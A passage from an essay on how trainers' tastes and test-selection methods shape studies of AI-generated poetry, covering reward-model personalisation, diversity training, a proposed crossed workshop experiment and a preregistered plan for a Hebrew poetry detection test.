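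Someone also has to decide what counts as a group. Oh and colleagues group raters by country in their method, Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization. Before training a reward model on one country's ratings, they drop the pairs of replies where a general model already agrees with the raters, which leaves between a third and a half of the data. They give each remaining pair less weight the more strongly the general model favoured the reply the raters rejected. At the default setting, a pair gets two thirds of the full weight if the general model gave the rejected reply a 60% chance of winning, and a ninth if that chance was 90%.

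With the weaker of the two general models, accuracy averaged 58.6% across seven countries before any further training. Ordinary training on each country's ratings raised it to 62.1%, and the full method, after tuning, raised it to 63.4%. Choosing the pairs carefully seems to have mattered, because a random selection of the same size did worse. But the stronger general model gained less than half a percentage point. The tests were also small. Each used 15% of a country's participants, and a country could qualify with just over 20, so a test could include only about three people.

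The weighting used by Oh and colleagues suits some purposes better than others. It is meant to avoid learning from mistakes or extreme views, and a trainer's very strong disagreement with the general model may be a sign of either. In poetry, though, that disagreement may be the reason for hiring the trainer. If the general model scores greeting-card verse highly, a poet's firmest rejections of it would count least.

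Nationality is also a crude guide to taste, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that treating each country as one culture can hide its minorities. All their data was in English, including the ratings from Chile, Mexico and Israel. For literature, grouping trainers by what they choose would probably make more sense. The writing students studied by Marco and colleagues had similar backgrounds, but their preferences fell into two distinct profiles.

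### Letting readers choose

A company could go further and let each reader decide whose taste applies. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, tested whether a program can learn one person's taste in literature. They had 60 people each read 100 pairs of passages and choose the one they preferred in each pair. The passages were about 150 words long and came from novels, poems, online stories and AI output. Three people judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance, with an average kappa of 0.14.

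The researchers then trained a small reward model for each reader. These models correctly predicted their reader's choices 75.8% of the time, and were right about 70% of the time after training on only 15 pairs. A model trained on majority verdicts correctly predicted those verdicts 67.7% of the time. Personal taste therefore seems easier to learn than collective taste.

But the way the researchers measured accuracy favoured the personal models. They trained each one in ten rounds, tested it after every round on at most ten pairs, and kept the best score. If ten programs guessed at random and independently, the best of them would get about 74% of ten pairs right on average. Ten versions of the same model are much more alike than ten independent guessers, so keeping the best score inflated the results by less than this, but by an unknown amount. The collective model was tested on up to 200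 pairs, so luck affected its score much less. The study suggests that personal reward models for literature are possible, but doesn't show that they beat a collective one.

It also found that people's descriptions of their tastes and reading habits did little to improve the predictions. Asking readers to compare 15 pairs, which would take perhaps half an hour, might therefore serve them better than a menu with options such as "literary" and "light".

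In the PRISM-X conversations, a person's own ratings added little to what the model had gained from everyone's. Gârbacea is more optimistic, arguing that personalisation can serve minorities better without making the model worse for anyone else. But Gârbacea also warns of filter bubbles, manipulation and the freezing of people's current values, and proposes limits on how far a model may adapt. In literature the main risk is probably boredom, since a reader who always gets free verse has little chance of discovering that she likes sonnets.

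### Training for a range

A developer can reward variety directly instead of modelling different tastes. The training in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) selects unusual responses from those whose reward passes a threshold. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives extra weight to good texts that differ from others written for the same prompt. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) rewards quality and differences in meaning together.

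These methods could stop a small majority from taking over 92% of the output. They don't remove the trainers' taste, because a reward model's scores still determine which texts are good enough. If every rhymed poem scores below the threshold, the model will learn to write varied but unrhymed poems.

A program also has to measure variety, and it may measure the wrong kind. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* looked at how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall. Both became more uniform even under training designed to preserve diversity. Stories can differ in wording and subject and still all end with the hero feeling better.

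### Does a good voice need few trainers?

An editor might object to most of this, because good books usually reflect strong, rather narrow tastes, and 55 poets revising one poem would probably ruin it. The Efron poems have a recognisable voice, perhaps partly because only two people coached the model. A committee might have objected to the drawer of years.

The objection is right about a single voice, but a company need not have only one. A publisher can employ editors with incompatible tastes as long as they don't all edit the same book. Similarly, Tohar and Leshem could coach one poet, two admirers of Alterman another, and two Mizrahi poets a third, with separate notes or a separate reward model for each poet. Each voice would then have an effective number of trainers close to two, and the collection would still be varied.

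Training separate voices costs more, and each would pass on its trainers' assumptions undiluted. But the company could name the trainers, as publishers often name an anthology's editor, and readers who disliked one voice could try another. With a pooled model, readers could not hold particular trainers responsible or switch to another voice.

### Changing the lessons

The second remedy is to vary the curriculum. The Hebrew workshop taught one principle at a time. Another team might begin with ten whole poems and ask the model what they have in common, and a third might spend a month on how poems end.

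Combining such lessons in one long conversation would bring back the pooling problem. If one set of notes contains "end on an image" and another contains "say plainly what you mean", the model may follow whichever is more recent or produce a bland compromise. Varied lessons are more likely to produce varied poems if each set of notes stays in its own conversation.

To learn which lessons matter, researchers would need to change one thing at a time, because the principles, the example poems and the order could each have an effect. A researcher who replaces the lesson on allusion and also moves it to the start won't know which change made the difference.

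It also matters who writes the curriculum. When trainers design their own, as Tohar and Leshem did, their taste affects both what they teach and how they judge the results. Trainers may teach somebody else's curriculum badly, since a poet who hates rhyme is unlikely to teach it well. A shared curriculum will also tend to make different teams' poems more alike. An experiment that varies only the teams or only the lessons would therefore not separate the effects of the two.

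### Thirty-six workshops

A crossed experiment would separate the effects of the trainers from those of the lessons. Six teams of two trainers would each teach the same two curricula three times, for a total of 36 workshops. Each workshop would start from a fresh conversation with the same version of the same model. For comparison, the researchers would also ask the uncoached model for the same number of poems in new conversations.

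Each team makes more than one attempt because a model can write quite different poems after the same lesson. If two teams' poems differ no more than the poems from two attempts by one team, there is no reason to attribute the difference to the trainers.

Suppose the researchers measure the percentage of each workshop's poems that mention a sound. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 18 between repeats by the same team and 12 between the six teams' averages. Each team's average covers six workshops, so luck contributes about 18 ÷ 6, or 3, of that 12. The remaining 9 or so comes from differences between the teams.

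> team's share = team variance ÷ (team variance + repeat variance) = 9 ÷ (9 + 18) = 1/3

A third of the variation among workshops with the same curriculum would then be due to the team. The same data would show how much the two curricula differ on average, and whether some teams change more than others when they switch curricula.

With only six teams, the estimate would be rough. By a simple calculation, the 95% interval around that third would run from about 9% to 79%. Doubling the number of teams would narrow the interval more than doubling the number of repeats would.

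Even the smaller version is a lot of work. Fourteen two-hour sessions make 28 hours per workshop, or about 1,000 hours for all 36, and each session needs two trainers. At the rates Community Alignment paid, the trainers' time would cost between about $56,000 and $181,000. A team that taught its six workshops one after another, at the original pace of seven months each, would need three and a half years. The researchers would have to shorten the course and use an open model that nobody can withdraw halfway through. They should also vary the order in which teams teach the two curricula, because trainers will get better with practice and may start steering the model towards lines that worked before.

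The experiment would be more convincing if the researchers recorded the teams' tastes first. Every team could judge the same 100 pairs of poems before its first workshop, and the researchers could recruit teams whose choices clearly differ. The researchers could then predict which team's poems will rhyme least or mention silence most. A correct prediction would be stronger evidence of the trainers' influence than a difference noticed afterwards.

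## How should the texts for a test be chosen?

In any experiment on coaching, someone has to choose which poems the readers will see. If the trainers choose, their taste can affect the results through both their teaching and their selection.

Suppose a coached model writes 30 poems and 12 of them end on an image, as its trainers think a poem should. Without coaching, nine would have. If the trainers pick 20 of the 30 poems for the test and include all 12, then 60% of the tested poems end on an image. Coaching raised the share by 10 percentage points, from 30% to 40%, but anyone who counts only the tested poems will think it rose by 30.

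### Thirty poems, eighteen tested

For the Hebrew blind test, Tohar and colleagues asked the coached GPT-4 for 30 poems with the request "Please generate X poems" and no instructions about style. They picked 20, then lost two to problems with the audio recordings. They report picking poems to reduce near-duplicates and broaden the range of topics, not to find the best ones. They don't say which of them did the picking, or how similar two poems had to be to count as near-duplicates.

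If quality follows a bell curve, choosing the best two thirds of a large batch of poems raises the average by about 0.55 standard deviations, or 0.53 for a batch of only 30. The average tested poem would then be better than about 70% of what the model wrote.

That is close to an upper limit, because it assumes that the pickers and the readers agree about quality. If they agreed only as much as the poets and students in Kaufman and colleagues' haiku study (a correlation of 0.22), picking would raise quality, as the readers judge it, by about 0.12 standard deviations. Picking by taste helps a model most when the test's readers share the trainers' taste.

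Readers are more likely to think a human wrote a poem if they like it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten English poems and guessed who wrote each one. Each extra point on a seven-point rating scale was associated with an 11.5-percentage-point higher chance that the reader would guess "human". If the Efron poems' average ratings had a standard deviation of half a point, testing the best 20 would add roughly three percentage points to their share of "human" guesses. This is a rough guess, because the estimate describes how a reader's guesses vary with their own ratings, not how poems differ from one another. But three percentage points is more than the two-point gap in the Hebrew test.

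The criterion the researchers did use isn't quite neutral either, since sameness is a well-documented weakness of AI writing. A reader who found a "drawer of years" in two of six poems might well get suspicious. How often that would have happened depends on the batch. If the 30 poems included ten pairs of very similar poems, about 7% of readers would have received both poems from a pair among their three Efron poems. If 11 of the 30 were variations on one poem, 30% of readers would have received at least two of them. Removing ten poems eliminates the repetition in both cases, but it would hardly have affected the result in the first and could have affected it a good deal in the second.

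The researchers could find out fairly cheaply by showing the ten rejected poems to new readers along with the 18 that they tested.

### What happens when nobody picks

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, compared the two approaches directly. They gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the first two lines of poems by professionals such as Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and had it write several continuations of each. Some readers saw the continuations the two researchers had agreed were best, while others saw ones drawn at random from the same outputs. Each reader saw ten pairs of poems, with one human poem and one by GPT-2 in each pair, and could earn money by correctly saying which was which.

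Readers were right in an average of 5.37 out of ten rounds when the researchers picked GPT-2's poems, and in 6.55 when they drew them at random. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two conditions, but the figures are clear.) Based on the published statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.6 to 1.7 rounds. Picking also made GPT-2's poems more popular. Readers in a separate group preferred the human poem in 6.23 out of ten rounds against picked poems and in 6.69 against random ones.

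*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* describes these differences as small. That seems fair for the preferences but not for the guesses, because readers couldn't reliably tell the poems apart when the researchers had picked them, but could when they hadn't. The paper's subtitle, that people cannot differentiate AI poetry from human poetry, was true only of the picked poems.

The detection rates themselves are out of date. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its poems often turned into nonsense, so the best of several was probably much better than the average one. Choosing the best poem makes less difference when a model's poems are all competent and rather alike. The same selection might therefore have had a smaller effect on GPT-4's Hebrew poems, but nobody has measured it.

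### Which human poems?

Researchers also choose the human-written poems, and this choice can matter as much. Tohar and colleagues matched their 20 human poems with the Efron poems for language and length. But the pool of human poets included Nathan Zach, and the paper lists him among the poets whose style the model had learned to write in.

Including him makes sense if the question is whether Efron can pass as a member of Zach's school. But it makes a tie more likely than a pool drawn from Hebrew poetry in general would. It could also have made a tie less likely if some readers recognised a famous poem and so knew that a person wrote it. The full list of human poems promised in the paper doesn't seem to be there, so it's hard to judge how many came from poets the model had imitated. A pool with plenty of rhymed verse by Alterman would have been a different test, because the model had failed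 to learn rhyme.

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had the opposite problem in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024), the source of the ratings that Chen and colleagues reanalysed. Their taste had little chance to affect the AI poems. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. According to Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, they used the first five outputs for each poet regardless of quality. Readers correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and another group rated the AI poems more highly than the human ones. These results also come from an old model. Most of the objections to the study were about the human poems.

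Literary Hub's *On the report of poetry's death* notes that all ten poets were white and that the poems supposedly came from a little-known website that doesn't guarantee its texts and has no page for Lasky. In *We’ll always want poems with a human connection*, Stone argues that most of the poets are from past ages, and that it isn't hard to disguise yourself as someone "chiefly known for the odd clothes they wear". The Bookseller's *Radical technology* favours including innovative living poets such as Fran Lock and Verity Spott. Davis suspects that Longfellow, Kipling or Robert Frost would have got a better reception.

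The changes these critics want might push the result in different directions. People who seldom read poetry might well like Frost more than the poems they were given, and Lock or Spott less. Informed readers might find the experimental poets easiest to tell from a machine. The choice of judges matters too. Jessica (2024), who has a degree in experimental poetry, got every answer right in a quiz based on the study. In *What genre of writing is AI generated poetry*, she suspects that people without such a background can prefer the imitation.

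No set of human poems is neutral, so researchers can at best specify which poetry they mean and sample it fairly. "Poems by famous English-language poets" is too vague. Four of the five Chaucer poems were in Middle English, so a reader who found them incomprehensible was partly reacting to the age of the language.

### Writing the rules down first

Preregistration means publishing a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before carrying it out. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) traces the practice to clinical trials. Researchers put the plan on a public website that records the date, follow it as closely as they can, and report any departures. If they had to state in advance how they would choose poems, they couldn't try several selections and report the one that gave the best result.

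In a stricter form, called a registered report, other scientists review the plan before the study begins. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens reported in 2021 that 96% of a sample of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, but only 44% of registered reports did. Researchers may save their riskier ideas for registered reports, which would explain part of the gap, but it's large enough to suggest that ordinary papers leave out or reshape many disappointing results.

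Research on language models has been slower to adopt the practice. In 2021, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer wrote in *Preregistering NLP research* that their field rarely discussed it. They proposed questions that a plan should answer and argued for registered reports. Some experiments that compare human and AI writing had registered plans, including both studies by Köbis and Mossink, but the analyses by Chen and colleagues did not.

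### A plan for a poetry test

Tohar and colleagues call for preregistered selection criteria but don't draft any. A plan for a new test of a coached Hebrew poet might read as follows.

1. An assistant who took no part in the coaching will collect 100 poems from the coached model, using the workshop's notes, and 100 from the same version of the model in fresh conversations without the notes. Every request will say "Please write a poem in Hebrew" and ask for one poem. The assistant will save all 200 poems with the dates and settings.
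2. A program will drop any poem that breaks off, has fewer than 20 or more than 120 words, or repeats eight words in a row from a published poem. If two poems share a whole line, it will drop the later one. The researchers will report how many poems each rule removed.
3. The program will draw 60 of the remaining poems at random from each set. The trainers will not see the selection until the test is over. If a recording fails, the next poem in the random order will replace it.
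4. The program will also draw 60 human poems published in Hebrew since 1960: 20 in free verse and 20 in rhyme or metre from a named anthology, and 20 from current magazines. The same length limits will apply, and the program will skip any poet whose style the trainers taught.
5. A survey company will recruit 400 fluent readers of Hebrew, half of them with humanities degrees. Each will read nine poems, three of each kind, without knowing the proportions, and say whether a person or a machine wrote each one. The company will replace readers who fail a simple question about a poem's content, and the researchers will report how many failed.
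6. The main results will be two gaps in the share of poems that readers call human: coached against human, and coached against uncoached. Each will have a 95% confidence interval that allows for differences between readers and between poems. The researchers will call the coached and human poems practically alike only if the whole interval lies within ten points of zero. They will label every other comparison as exploratory.

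The plan fixes the wording of the prompt because prompts can affect the result. In an experiment with GPT-4, the novelist Béchard found that poems written under many constraints passed as human more often than poems written under few. A researcher who could change the prompt after seeing the poems would have another way to select them.

The rule about copying comes from Porter and Machery's data, where Davis noticed that one of the "AI" poems was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing. The researchers had taken the first five outputs regardless of quality, which kept their own taste out of the selection but also allowed a copied poem into the test.

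Exclusion rules can also hide a model's failures, so the plan reports how many poems each rule removed. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote Japanese haiku until each had at least three per season with the correct number of sounds and a suitable season word. Some models failed far more often than others, but each ended up with a full set of 12 correct haiku. The paper reports the failure rates in an appendix, and without them a reader could easily think that all six models had mastered the form.

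The number of poems matters as well as the number of readers, because some texts pass as human much more easily than others. Oddi and colleagues found large differences between individual haiku. In a public test of 50 pictures that Chen and colleagues also analysed, one AI picture was thought to be made by a person by 9% of respondents, and another by 83%. The Hebrew test detected no such differences, but each poem was judged only about eight times.

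Suppose the poems' chances of passing as human have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With 20 poems of each kind, the chance selection of poems would typically shift the gap between two kinds by nearly four points, however many people took part. With 60 of each kind, the shift would be about two points. If 400 readers vary as much as those in the Hebrew test did, the confidence interval would extend about six points on either side of the estimate. If there were no true gap between the coached and human poems, a study of this size would have roughly a four-in-five chance of showing that they were practically alike.

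### Random draws and outside editors

A random draw shows what a model usually writes, and nobody's taste affects the selection. But readers may not be able to tell which of the texts a machine wrote. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026) drew 600 poems at random from a large collection of human and AI poetry in classical Chinese. Four readers with more than ten years of literary education judged all 600 and were right about 51% of the time on average.

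The objection to random draws is that poetry isn't published that way. Poets discard drafts, editors reject most submissions, and later readers forget most of what editors accept. The poems by established poets in the Hebrew test had been through much harsher selection than picking 20 out of 30. On this view, an unselected AI poem is at a disadvantage. The haiku study had this imbalance, since its human poems were contest winners and its AI poems only had to meet the formal rules. Even so, with GPT-5's haiku, readers judged correctly whether a poem was human or AI only 49.3% of the time.

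To test the model's best work, someone has to select it, but it needn't be the trainers. Outside editors could choose 40 poems from an unlabelled pile of 100 coached and 100 uncoached ones. Even before any reader saw the selection, about 20 coached poems in it would suggest that coaching had little effect on the editors' choices, and 35 would suggest a large effect.

Editors have tastes too, and if they come from the same circle as the trainers, their choices could reintroduce much of the trainers' taste. Using two or three editors from different schools would help, provided that each chooses texts alone and the researchers keep the lists separate.

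For a study of what trainers pass on, the random draw is the better main test because it shows how often the model's habits actually occur. Editors' picks would make a good second test, and Köbis and Mossink likewise used both methods. After the main test, the trainers could also pick their own 40 poems. Comparing their picks with the random draw would show how much their taste would have changed the test.

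### Limits of a registered plan

A preregistered rule for choosing texts can still be biased. For example, "The trainers will choose the 20 poems that they consider most successful" is clear but would favour the trainers' taste. Köbis and Mossink picked poems themselves in both of their preregistered studies. They disclosed this, and in the second study they added a random draw for comparison.

A registered study can also have a weak comparison. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* tested a registered prediction that people would rate a computer's moral judgements above human ones when they didn't know the source. Undergraduates had written the human passages, so even much higher ratings for the computer would be little evidence of how it compares with moral philosophers. Reviewers of a registered report could raise a problem like this while there was still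 time to fix it, but registering a plan without review leaves the problem in place.

Rules can't prevent accidents like the loss of two recordings in the Hebrew test, but a plan can include a way to replace the poems. If researchers honestly report any departure from the plan, readers can judge whether it mattered.

A dated plan is usually weaker evidence in a test of a language model than in a clinical trial. A trial takes months or years, so a dated plan is good evidence that the researchers hadn't yet seen the results. But anyone can generate 200 poems in an afternoon, read them, delete them, and then register a rule that favours the model. This is harder if an outsider generates the poems after registration, or if the researchers publish every poem with records of when the model wrote it. A trainer who has coached the model for seven months will still know its habits, so an outsider should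 probably write the exclusion rules too.

Registration also doesn't change the model. If its trainers taught it to end every poem on an image, a fair draw will be full of poems that do so. Readers will see the habit accurately, but changing it requires changing the lessons, the notes or the trainers.
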